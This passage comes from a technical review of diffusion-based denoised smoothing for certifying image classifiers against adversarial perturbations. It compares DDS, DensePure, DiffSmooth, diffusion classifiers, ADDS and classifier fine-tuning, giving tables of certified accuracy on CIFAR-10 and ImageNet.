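Suppose 60% of the images that could have produced a certain noisy copy show a dog and 40% show a wolf. The full many-step process returns a sharp dog in 60% of runs and a sharp wolf in 40%, so even a perfect classifier would output "wolf" in 40% of runs. One-step denoising returns the same blurred animal every time, and a classifier that works on blurred images can output "dog" every time. Carlini and colleagues describe the many-step process as "pushing part of the classification task onto the denoiser", since the denoiser determines how to fill in the image.

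They also argue for a single step on the basis of information. At the first step the network already has everything that the noisy copy reveals about the original, and every later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. The argument is sound but incomplete, because averaging loses information too. A classifier trained on sharp photographs might label a sharp guess more accurately than a faithful blur, so only an experiment can show whether one step works better than many.

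Carlini and colleagues support one-step denoising with example images. At σ = 1.0, one-step images are blurred but mostly faithful to the original. The full process produces photorealistic images with invented detail, but many of these show something other than the original subject, and BEiT mislabels them. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of more steps on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, with one denoised image and one vote per noisy copy, and found that certified accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. They suspect that the added randomness is the cause. A CIFAR-10 result from Carlini and colleagues is consistent with this, since a deterministic many-step procedure, which adds no fresh noise, gave higher accuracy than one step.

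The full process would also take far more computation. At σ = 0.5, a model with 1,000 timesteps on the cosine schedule would need about 500 passes for every noisy copy. Randomness in the denoiser does not itself prevent certification. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify a guided many-step process in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, using a different kind of proof.

### Why diffusion models beat purpose-built denoisers

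In an experiment with seven CIFAR-10 denoisers, Carlini and colleagues found that a network trained for a single noise level does worse than a diffusion model. This is surprising because DDS uses only one step at one noise level, so most of what a diffusion model can do goes unused. The table gives the accuracy of the pretrained ViT on single images denoised in one step, without voting.

| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
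|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| All from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| All from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained at one noise level is nearly useless at others, even when the test images are less noisy than the training images. With the denoiser trained at σ = 0.5, accuracy at σ = 0.25 is 14.5%, little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

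At all three test levels, the denoiser trained on three levels does better than the one trained on the test level alone. The ideal denoiser for a given σ is the same function regardless of the other training levels, so those levels must help the network approximate it. Carlini and colleagues do not explain how. One plausible explanation is that the network learns overall shapes from heavy noise and texture from light noise, and needs both to denoise an image at σ = 0.5. Not every level helps at every σ, though. At σ = 0.25, training on noise up to 0.25 gives 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained, and at σ = 1.0, training on the full range does slightly worse than training on the range from 0 to 1.0.

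The wider range of training noise accounts for part of the advantage over the 2020 denoisers, but cannot account for all of it. The seven networks differed only in their training noise, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of a larger network or a better design. There was also no such experiment on ImageNet, where the improvement was greatest and the diffusion model had over half a billion parameters.

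### The weakness at large radii

The advantage of DDS shrinks as the radius grows, and at ε = 3.0 on ImageNet the best networks trained on noise performed better. Carlini and colleagues suggest that diffusion models "hallucinate" content in very noisy images. In their explanation, the model produces features of another class instead of recovering the faint trace of the correct one, and the classifier labels those features.

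Their pictures only partly support this. The clear cases of invented content come from the full many-step process, which DDS does not use, while the one-step images beside them are mostly faithful. If one-step denoising regularly turned images into convincing members of one wrong class, most votes would go to that class. Jeong and Shin measured how the votes are distributed when DDS fails, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. No label received a majority for 43.8% of test images, and a wrong label did for only 7.6%. A consistent mistake of the denoiser can thus explain about 15% of the failures. They trace such mistakes to biases in the diffusion model, such as a background that pulls the output towards a certain class. The other failures could still include hallucinations, if different noisy copies turned into different wrong classes, but votes would also scatter if the noise had hidden the object.

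Comparing classifiers behind the same denoiser suggests another cause. Carlini and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide-ResNet as well as the ViT. Jeong and Shin used the same ImageNet diffusion model, also with 10,000 noisy copies, but replaced BEiT with a smaller transformer. They took this transformer from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet photographs. The table compares clean accuracy before and after smoothing.

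| Noise level σ | ImageNet, BEiT | ImageNet, CLIP transformer | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 88.6% | 85.2% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 78.8% | 88.1% | 83.8% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 65.8% | 77.0% | 65.8% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 30.6% | 49.5% | 33.2% |

The gap between the two ImageNet classifiers grows from 3.4 points on clean photographs to 29 points at σ = 1.0, and the gap between the two CIFAR-10 classifiers grows from 2.7 points to 16. Hallucination cannot explain these gaps, because an image that had become another class would mislead both classifiers in a pair. Many denoised images must still be recognisable as the right class to a classifier that can cope with their blur and artefacts. The majority rule exaggerates the difference, since a small drop in vote share is enough to change the outcome when an image's vote is close, but the gap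 widens on both datasets.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the ViT's lead over the Wide-ResNet to its greater tolerance of the change that noising and denoising make to images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) aims to correct this change, which is a covariate shift. Jang and colleagues also blame it for errors that a classifier makes on denoised images before fine-tuning. A large part of the weakness at high noise therefore lies in the classifier, and further training can address it.

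The small number of samples also lowers the last ImageNet figure. With 100,000 noisy copies instead of 10,000, an image could lose about 100 votes, rather than three, and still reach a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0. Some of the images missing from the 13.1% may have failed because there were too few samples rather than because of the denoiser.

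## Denoising in several steps and voting over several denoised images

DDS runs the diffusion model once for each noisy copy and gives the classifier a blurred image. Later methods run the model tens, hundreds or even thousands of times per copy to increase the vote share. Each test image needs thousands of copies, so one extra run per copy adds thousands of runs per image. The gain is worthwhile only if a simpler use of the same computation could not have achieved it.

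### Many steps without fresh noise

Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler. Unlike the full generating process, it adds no fresh noise, so the same noisy image always produces the same output. At each step it estimates the clean image and moves the current image part of the way towards that estimate. It corrects every step except the last with a second estimate, so 18 steps take 35 calls to the diffusion model.

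The table gives the accuracy of two pretrained classifiers on single denoised CIFAR-10 images, without voting, averaged over five runs. These accuracies are not certified.

| Classifier | Denoising | Model calls | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 1 | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic sampler | 35 | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT | One step | 1 | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
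| ViT | Deterministic sampler | 35 | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

At σ = 1.0, the sampler adds 18 points for the Wide-ResNet but only three for the ViT, which nearly eliminates the ViT's 15-point lead under one-step denoising. The sampler starts from the same noisy image as the one-step denoiser, so it has no more information about the original. Most of the Wide-ResNet's deficit must therefore have come from its difficulty with blurred images rather than from missing information.

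At the speed that Carlini and colleagues measured for DDS, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with the sampler would take about 70 minutes instead of two. Keeping the total computation fixed would reduce the number of noisy copies from 100,000 to about 2,900 and lower the maximum certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 2.8σ. Consistency models, which are derived from diffusion models, might avoid the extra computation because they learn to jump to the end of such a denoising path in a single call.

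### A vote inside the vote

DensePure, the method of Xiao and colleagues, keeps the random many-step process and corrects for its randomness by voting. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image and find the matching timestep, as in DDS.
2. Run the reverse process from that timestep, skipping most timesteps so that only b steps remain.
3. Classify the resulting image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times on the same noisy copy with different random seeds. The most frequent label becomes this copy's single vote.
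5. Repeat everything with new noisy copies and compute the certified radius from their votes.

Xiao and colleagues use b = 10 and K = 40, the value at which certified accuracy stops rising. Each noisy copy requires 400 calls to the diffusion model and 40 to the classifier, compared with one of each in DDS.

The inner vote can raise the outer vote share considerably. In the earlier dog-and-wolf example, if every noisy copy has a 60% chance of being denoised into a dog, one random denoised image per copy gives a certified radius of about 0.25σ. With 40 denoised images per copy, "dog" wins the inner vote on about 90% of copies if a coin toss settles ties, and the radius rises to about 1.3σ. But if only 40% of the plausible originals show a dog, the inner vote cuts the share of "dog" from 40% to about 10%.

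Xiao and colleagues also analyse when denoising returns the right class. They simplify the reverse process to one that always returns the single most probable original. Let x be the clean image, x′ an image of another class and y the image to be denoised. Writing p for how common an image is, x is more probable than x′ exactly when

(y − x)·(x′ − x) < ‖x′ − x‖²/2 + σ² log( p(x)/p(x′) ).

This inequality describes a flat boundary between x and x′, which lies halfway between them if both images are equally common and moves towards x′ if x is more common. For example, if σ = 0.5, the images are a distance of 2 apart and x is three times as common as x′, the boundary lies 1.14 from x instead of 1.0.

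Every image of another class adds such a boundary, and together these boundaries enclose a convex region around x. Inside this region, denoising cannot return an image of the wrong class. Returning a different image of the right class is also harmless, so the full safe region is the union of the convex regions around all images of that class. This union can extend much further from x than the region around x alone.

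The analysis explains why common images far from other classes should be easy to protect, but it does not provide the certificate. p is unknown for real photographs, and DensePure never finds the most probable original. Its vote instead estimates the most probable class, which is the better target for a classifier. This may not be the class of the most probable original, since another class can have a higher total probability if it contains many fairly probable images.

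### Why the outer certificate remains valid

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also covers a base classifier f that makes random choices. The vote share p then averages over both those choices and the noise η, and the proof needs no changes. An inner vote over several denoised images is part of f. It needs no confidence bound of its own, because a wrong inner majority only adds one wrong vote to the outer count.

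After η is added, the program may use the noisy copy but not the original image, and it must make fresh inner random draws for each copy. CERTIFY must also count only one vote per noisy copy. With 10,000 copies and 40 inner votes each, the sample size is 10,000, not 400,000. The 40 denoised images of one copy share the same η and tend to agree, so counting them as independent votes could produce a radius that is too large.

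### What DensePure gained

The size of DensePure's gain over DDS depends on which DDS results it is compared with. The table lists the certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues published for DDS, the accuracy Xiao and colleagues got when they reran it, and DensePure's accuracy.

| Dataset | ε | DDS, published | DDS, rerun | DensePure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 76.7% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
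| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.0% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 45.3% | 41.6% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3% | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 38.1% | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 29.5% | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 13.1% | 19.0% | 25.8% |

The average gain over the rerun is about 7 points on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The average gain over the published figures is about 12 points on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10. The rerun is the better baseline on both datasets because the same group ran both methods with the same models.

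A weaker classifier benefits more, as it did with the deterministic sampler. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, DensePure raised clean accuracy from 77% to 80% with BEiT and from 73% to 81% with a Wide-ResNet.

### Repeating only the cheap part

Denoising takes nearly all the time in DDS. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, timed the certification of one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies on an RTX A6000 graphics card. The diffusion model took 553 seconds and a ResNet-50 classifier took 11. They therefore denoise each copy once and repeat only the classification:

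1. Denoise the noisy copy in one step.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ′, no larger than σ, to the denoised image. Do this m times.
3. Classify the m versions with a network trained on noisy images, and average its class confidences.
4. Count the class with the highest average as the copy's single vote.

The radius formula uses only σ, because the local noise σ′ is added after denoising and is part of f. With m = 21, certifying an ImageNet image took 776 seconds, 38% longer than with m = 1. On CIFAR-10, where denoising is faster, raising m from 1 to 21 increased the time from 97 to 240 seconds.

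Adding noise back after denoising helps because the classifier was trained on noisy images rather than clean-looking ones. Denoising is also necessary. When Zhang and colleagues skipped it and added the local noise directly to noisy copies of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 32.0% with σ′ = 0.25 and to 2.2% with σ′ = 0.5.

They also compared DiffSmooth with DDS at an equal number of classifier predictions. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, including the results without a denoiser and with the full number of copies. The DiffSmooth rows use a classifier trained in the ordinary way on noisy images. The second row shows the better result from two noise-trained classifiers at each radius.

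| Method | Noisy copies | Predictions per copy | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, clean-trained classifier | 10,000 | 1 | 67.4% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% |
| DDS, noise-trained classifier | 10,000 | 1 | 48.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Noise-trained classifier, no denoiser | 10,000 | 1 | 66.4% | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| DiffSmooth | 2,000 | 5 | 65.4% | 54.8% | 42.4% | 30.2% | 26.8% |
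| DiffSmooth | 10,000 | 21 | 66.2% | 57.8% | 44.2% | 36.8% | 28.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe DDS and the smaller DiffSmooth run as using the same amount of computation, but DiffSmooth denoised only a fifth as many copies. They report that it took about two minutes per image, while DDS took more than nine. DiffSmooth's certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 was still 9 points higher, so its advantage over DDS with this classifier does not come from extra computation. However, this result requires a classifier trained for noise, and the main convenience of DDS is that it doesn't need one.

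The result is less clear with BEiT, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on noisy images for 30 epochs. With 2,000 copies and five predictions each, DiffSmooth certified 60.0% at ε = 1.0, compared with the published 54.3% for DDS. Xiao and colleagues reached 59.8% when they reran DDS, which would reduce the difference to 0.2 percentage points. With 10,000 copies and 21 predictions each, DiffSmooth reached 63.2%.

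The number of copies matters even more at ε = 1.5, where the certified accuracy of DiffSmooth with BEiT fell from 53.0% with 10,000 copies to 40.1% with 2,000. With 2,000 copies, no image can receive a certified radius above 1.35 at σ = 0.5, so certifying at 1.5 requires σ = 1.0, which is harder.

The choice of σ′ involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii. For BEiT at σ = 1.0, σ′ = 0.12 gave 62.2% clean accuracy and 18.6% certified accuracy at ε = 3.0, while σ′ = 1.0 gave 50.8% and 24.8%.

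Zhang and colleagues support the design with a proof that the reverse process returns an image within a bounded distance of the original. This bound is too loose to explain the results. It is the distance between the noisy image and the original plus further terms, so it does not guarantee that denoising brings the image closer to the original.

### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion model that accepts a class name as an extra input can also act as the classifier. It should restore a noisy photograph of a dog better when the class name is "dog" than when it is "truck". A diffusion classifier tries every class and picks the one with the smallest restoration error.

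The theory behind it is Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class for an image x is the one under which x is most likely. Nobody can compute that likelihood exactly, but the training of diffusion models provides a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x | c) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E ‖ h(x_t, σ_t, c) − x ‖².

Here x_t is x with noise of level σ_t added, h is the denoiser given class c as input, the w_t are weights, and C is the same for every class.

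Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, prove that a diffusion classifier has a certified radius even without an outer vote, because it already adds noise to its input. That radius is small because the proof assumes the greatest possible sensitivity at every point along the attacker's path. They therefore put the classifier inside randomized smoothing, where it must classify noisy copies of x without seeing x itself.

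Their noised diffusion classifiers solve this in two ways. The exact version derives a likelihood bound for the noisy copy itself. The approximate version lets the one-step denoised image stand in for x. It adds more noise to the copy x_τ, restores the result under each class and compares it with this stand-in:

score(c) = Σ_{t>τ} w_t ‖ h(x_τ, σ_τ) − h(x_t, σ_t, c) ‖².

The copy's vote goes to the class with the lowest score. On CIFAR-10 with 100 noise levels, the approximate version certified 68.8% of images at ε = 0.5, compared with 60.0% for the exact version. Denoising the copy and giving the result to an ordinary diffusion classifier certified 53.1%. Chen and colleagues show that the approximate score amounts to averaging the exact score over many noisy versions of the denoised image, without extra computation.

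With 1,000 noise levels, the approximate version reached a certified accuracy of 82.2% at ε = 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. These figures are 4 to 6 points higher than DensePure's at the three smaller radii and 1 point higher at ε = 1.0, without the extra data used to train DensePure's ViT. But trying ten classes at 1,000 noise levels takes up to about 10,000 model calls for each noisy copy. Using 100 levels cuts this to about 1,000 calls and lowers certified accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points.

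Chen and colleagues reduce computation in two ways. First, they use the same noisy image for every class at each noise level, because random noise makes the restoration errors vary widely. Much of this variation cancels when they compare classes, and as few as eight levels were enough to preserve accuracy. Second, for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they measure the error for every class at a few noise levels, discard the classes far behind the best one, and use the remaining computation on the rest.

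Even so, the first pass over ImageNet takes at least 1,000 calls per noisy copy. On ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, the method certified 38.3% at ε = 0.5 and 32.8% at ε = 1.0, compared with 30.7% and 21.7% for DDS. These figures cannot be compared with full-resolution results, where the same l2 radius is a smaller change per pixel.

### Showing the image to the denoiser gradually

In DDS and DensePure, the denoiser receives only one noisy copy of the input. Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (ADDS), by Shpilevskiy and colleagues, uses the input repeatedly during denoising, adding noise each time. The proof for DDS and DensePure requires every step after the noise is added to depend only on the noisy copy, so ADDS needs a different proof.

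The proof uses Gaussian differential privacy, a measure of how much a random procedure reveals about its input. A procedure has privacy level μ if using its output to tell two neighbouring inputs apart is at least as hard as telling a bell curve centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. Adding noise σ to an image that an attacker may change by r gives μ = r/σ. This gives the same limit on the fall in the vote share as the proof by Cohen and colleagues.

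When a procedure looks at the input several times, the squares of the privacy levels add up. Four looks with noise 2σ reveal as much as one look with noise σ, so they support the same certificate. ADDS spends this budget as follows:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the finished image, and move that estimate a fraction s of the way towards the real input.
3. Mix the result with the current image and add fresh noise, as in ordinary generation. This noise hides part of what the step took from the input.
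4. Subtract the step's privacy cost from a total budget of 1/σ² for each pixel.
5. When the budget runs out, stop consulting the input. Finish the image with ordinary steps or with a single estimate, and classify it.

The amount of noise in step 3 depends on the image so far, so its privacy loss can't be fixed in advance. The certificate is still valid with a privacy filter, which is a rule that keeps the running total of privacy loss below the limit. The certified radius is then the usual one for noise level σ.

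Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared the methods on 250 ImageNet images, using the same diffusion model and BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, 1 inner vote | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, 5 inner votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| ADDS, 1 inner vote | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
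| ADDS, 5 inner votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| ADDS, single estimate at the end | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

DDS certifies the most images at σ = 1.0, but only one more than DensePure with five votes. At σ = 2.0, ADDS with five votes certifies 13 more images than DDS. The exact margins are uncertain with 250 test images, and the methods use different amounts of computation, since DDS makes one diffusion call per noisy copy whereas ADDS makes up to 20 for each denoised image.

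The version of ADDS in the last row makes a single estimate after its guided steps, with no inner vote. It still comes within two points of the five-vote version at the higher noise levels and beats it at σ = 1.0. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to the variance that unguided steps add.

Voting over several denoised versions of each noisy copy can also lower accuracy. At σ = 1.5, going from one vote to five raised DensePure's certified accuracy from 40.0% to 45.6%, but accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.2% when correct predictions too uncertain to certify were included. Voting strengthens whichever label leads on a noisy copy, so it helps on easy images and hurts on hard ones where a wrong label leads.

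### Could DDS use the same computation as well?

Based on timings by Zhang and colleagues, DensePure's 400 diffusion calls per noisy copy would take about 61 hours for one ImageNet test image with 10,000 copies. DDS takes about nine minutes for the same number of copies, so it could process about four million in 61 hours.

With more copies, DDS would measure the correct class's vote share more precisely but not increase it. To certify an image at ε = 1.0 with σ = 0.5, the correct class needs about 98.2% of the votes from 10,000 copies, or 97.7% from four million. Few images are likely to fall between these values, so DDS could not match DensePure at this radius by sampling more. More copies would help near the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify, where a few votes for other classes can prevent certification, and might reduce DensePure's seven-point lead at ε = 3.0.

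More seriously, DensePure's lead may not carry over to other models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 64×64 ImageNet images, DensePure had lower certified accuracy than DDS at three of four radii, including 29.3% against 30.7% at ε = 0.5 and 18.6% against 21.7% at ε = 1.0. It led only at ε = 0.75, by 1.4 points. Xiao and colleagues report that DensePure still gives useful certified accuracy with a much smaller setting of ten inner votes and two steps each. That takes 20 diffusion calls per copy, or about three hours per ImageNet image.

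## Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

Fine-tuning trains the classifier to recognise the blurred images that one-step denoising produces. The extra computation happens once, during training, and certification takes the same time as in DDS. The certificates remain valid if the weights stay fixed once certification begins.

### The two faults that denoising leaves

A classifier can mislabel a denoised image for two reasons. The first is covariate shift, where the image still shows the right object but looks unlike the sharp photographs the classifier was trained on. Further training can fix this. The second is a hallucinated image, which no longer shows the original class. A better classifier can do little about this problem.

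Covariate shift follows from the arithmetic of denoising. Write the noisy copy as x + σz, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and let ẑ be the diffusion model's estimate of z. One-step denoising subtracts the estimated noise:

x̂ = (x + σz) − σẑ = x + σ(z − ẑ).

The denoised image is therefore the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, derives the same result in the notation of diffusion models. If the estimate of one noise value is off by 0.1, the pixel is off by 0.025 at σ = 0.25 and by 0.1 at σ = 1.0.

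The error in the denoised image, σ(z − ẑ), grows with σ, but more slowly than this example suggests. Heavier noise makes up more of the noisy image and is therefore easier to estimate, so z − ẑ shrinks as σ rises. The product still grows on average, even for an ideal denoiser, because heavier noise hides more of the original image.

Hedayatnia and colleagues attribute the shift to how the diffusion model misestimates the noise. A better model would reduce the error but could not remove it, because even an ideal denoiser returns only an average of the possible original images.

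The error was measured on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, which were noised and then denoised in one step. It rose with σ in both l2 distance to the original and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on the internal features of neural networks. The denoised images were still much closer to the originals than the noisy copies were.

These distances do not distinguish between the two faults. A denoiser that turned every dog into a sharp wolf would produce large distances, even though its outputs would look just like training photographs. Hedayatnia and colleagues use "hallucination" as another name for covariate shift, whereas Jang and colleagues treat them as separate problems. The distinction matters for training because a blurred picture of a dog is still a useful example of a dog, but a picture in which the denoiser has replaced the dog with a wolf is not.

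Jeong and Shin found that some hallucinations come from biases in the diffusion model. Fine-tuning the denoiser might correct those. But no classifier can recover an image's class once heavy noise has hidden it.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on denoised training images. The ordinary loss for this is

L_FT = E [ −log F_y( D(x + η) ) ],

where D is the denoiser, y is the true label and F_y is the classifier's class confidence in y. For each training image, the program draws fresh noise, denoises the noisy copy once and adjusts the classifier to raise its confidence in the true label. The loss resembles the stability loss, but here the denoiser stays fixed while the classifier changes, and the target is the true label instead of the classifier's own answer.

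Fine-tuning takes little compute because the error signal doesn't have to pass back through the diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues call the compute negligible compared with training the diffusion model and the classifier. But fine-tuning requires access to the classifier's weights, so customers of a commercial vision service cannot use it. It also makes DDS less flexible if each noise level gets its own classifier, as in the experiments of Jang and colleagues.

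The table gives certified accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using the best noise level for each radius. Only the ViT was trained with data from outside CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Fine-tuned on denoised images | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet | Yes | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT | No | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
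| ViT | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the Wide-ResNet from 55.7% to 63.8% at ε = 0.5, about level with the untuned ViT. The ViT gained only 2.5 points, from 63.0% to 65.5%. It had less to gain because it already handled denoised images better.

After fine-tuning, the ViT and the Wide-ResNet are about level at ε = 0.75 and 1.0, given a margin of about one point on each figure. The ViT keeps its lead at smaller radii, and at σ = 0.25 its clean accuracy is 91.2%, compared with 85.9% for the Wide-ResNet. Much of the benefit of outside data at large radii therefore seems to have come from making the classifier tolerate denoised images, which the Wide-ResNet could learn to do from CIFAR-10 alone.

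Gains were larger at high noise, consistent with the derivation of the shift. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 rose from 13.6% to 29.9% for the Wide-ResNet and from 20.2% to 29.0% for the ViT. Clean accuracy also improved, rising at σ = 0.5 from 65.8% to 74.5% for the Wide-ResNet and from 77.0% to 81.5% for the ViT.

### Why the ordinary loss helps, and what it leaves out

The loss scores noisy copies one at a time, whereas the smoothed classifier combines them. Hedayatnia and colleagues connect the two with Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as −log, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, so

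−log E [ F_y( D(x + η) ) ] ≤ E [ −log F_y( D(x + η) ) ].

The right-hand side is the fine-tuning loss for one image. The left-hand side is the loss of a classifier that averages its class confidences over all noisy copies of that image. Suppose the classifier's confidence in the correct class is 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. The average confidence is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.20. Because the fine-tuning loss is an upper bound on the averaged classifier's loss, reducing it far enough reduces the averaged classifier's loss too.

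The argument does not account for the voting. DDS counts labels, so a low loss on the averaged confidence need not mean a large certified radius. A classifier with a confidence of 0.51 in the correct class on every copy wins a unanimous vote, and its loss on the averaged confidence is 0.67. A classifier with a confidence of 0.99 on 60% of copies and 0.01 on the rest has a lower loss (0.51) but wins only 60% of the votes.

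A simpler bound relates the fine-tuning loss directly to the votes. When the classifier mislabels a noisy copy of an image, its confidence in the right class is at most 0.5, so the loss on that copy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over an image's noisy copies is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or 14%, of the votes can be wrong, which guarantees a radius of about 1.06σ. Guaranteeing 2σ requires an average loss below 0.016, so a few misclassified copies with high loss can prevent this bound from guaranteeing a large radius.

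Hedayatnia and colleagues object that ordinary fine-tuning does too little for such severe cases, because random noise rarely produces them. Certification also uses random noise, so cases that are rare in training are also rare in the certification vote. Rare failures matter mainly at large radii, where the correct class needs almost every vote.

### Training on the most misleading noise

To make the classifier robust to severe cases, Hedayatnia and colleagues replace the average over noise with a maximum. The classifier should minimise

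E [ max over z of −log F_y( D(x + σz) ) ],

where the average now runs only over training images and their labels. Taken literally, the maximum is useless. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so some z would turn a photograph of a dog into an exact photograph of a truck. The method therefore starts from random noise and searches only nearby:

1. Draw random noise z for a training image.
2. Add the noise, denoise the image in one step and compute the classifier's loss for the true label.
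3. Trace the loss back through the classifier and the diffusion model to find whether each noise value should rise or fall to increase it.
4. Move every noise value by a fixed step in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as desired. An optional limit keeps each value close to its starting point.
6. Add the final noise to the clean image, denoise the result and train the classifier on it under the true label.

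The search used a single step, of size 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Even one step increases the computation needed for training, because it requires denoising each image twice and backpropagating the loss through the diffusion model.

For a CIFAR-10 image, z has 3,072 values, so a step of 0.1 in each moves z a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Random noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any fixed direction, so it would almost never reach that far in the direction of the step. The classifier therefore trains on noise that will hardly ever occur during certification.

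This can still help, because changing the noise is equivalent to attacking the image. If the search changes z by v, the noisy copy becomes

x + σ(z + v) = (x + σv) + σz,

which is what the classifier would receive if an attacker had changed x by σv before the program added the original noise. At σ = 0.5, the change has an l2 norm of 2.8, far beyond the radii that the experiments certify at that noise level. Although Hedayatnia and colleagues present the method as a remedy for noise misestimation, it is also a form of adversarial training. Its imagined attacker is stronger than a real one, who has to choose a change before seeing the noise.

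### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-110 classifier and certified 500 random test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table again shows results for the best noise level at each radius.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
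| Fine-tuning on misleading noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement at ε = 1.0 comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which adds almost 20 points, while the search for misleading noise adds 3.8. The search makes no difference at ε = 0.25 and helps most at 0.5 and 0.75.

The search sometimes lowers clean accuracy while increasing certified radii. At σ = 1.0, it lowered clean accuracy from 61.6% to 60.0% but raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 23.0% to 27.2%. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.4%. At σ = 0.5, the search improved both, raising clean accuracy from 72.8% to 75.2%.

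Ordinary fine-tuning does surprisingly well. At ε = 1.0, the ResNet-110 reached 42.8%, while the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet and ViT of Carlini and colleagues reached 36.4% and 35.5%. The margin of error for a sample of 500 images is about four points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The training recipe may explain some of it. The benefit of the search is therefore best judged by comparing results within the table, where the classifier and the test procedure are the same.

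On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a version of BEiT with 87 million parameters, less than a third the size of the BEiT-Large in the original DDS experiments. They tested it at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 on 100 randomly chosen images.

| ImageNet, BEiT-v2 base | ε = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
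| Fine-tuning on misleading noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

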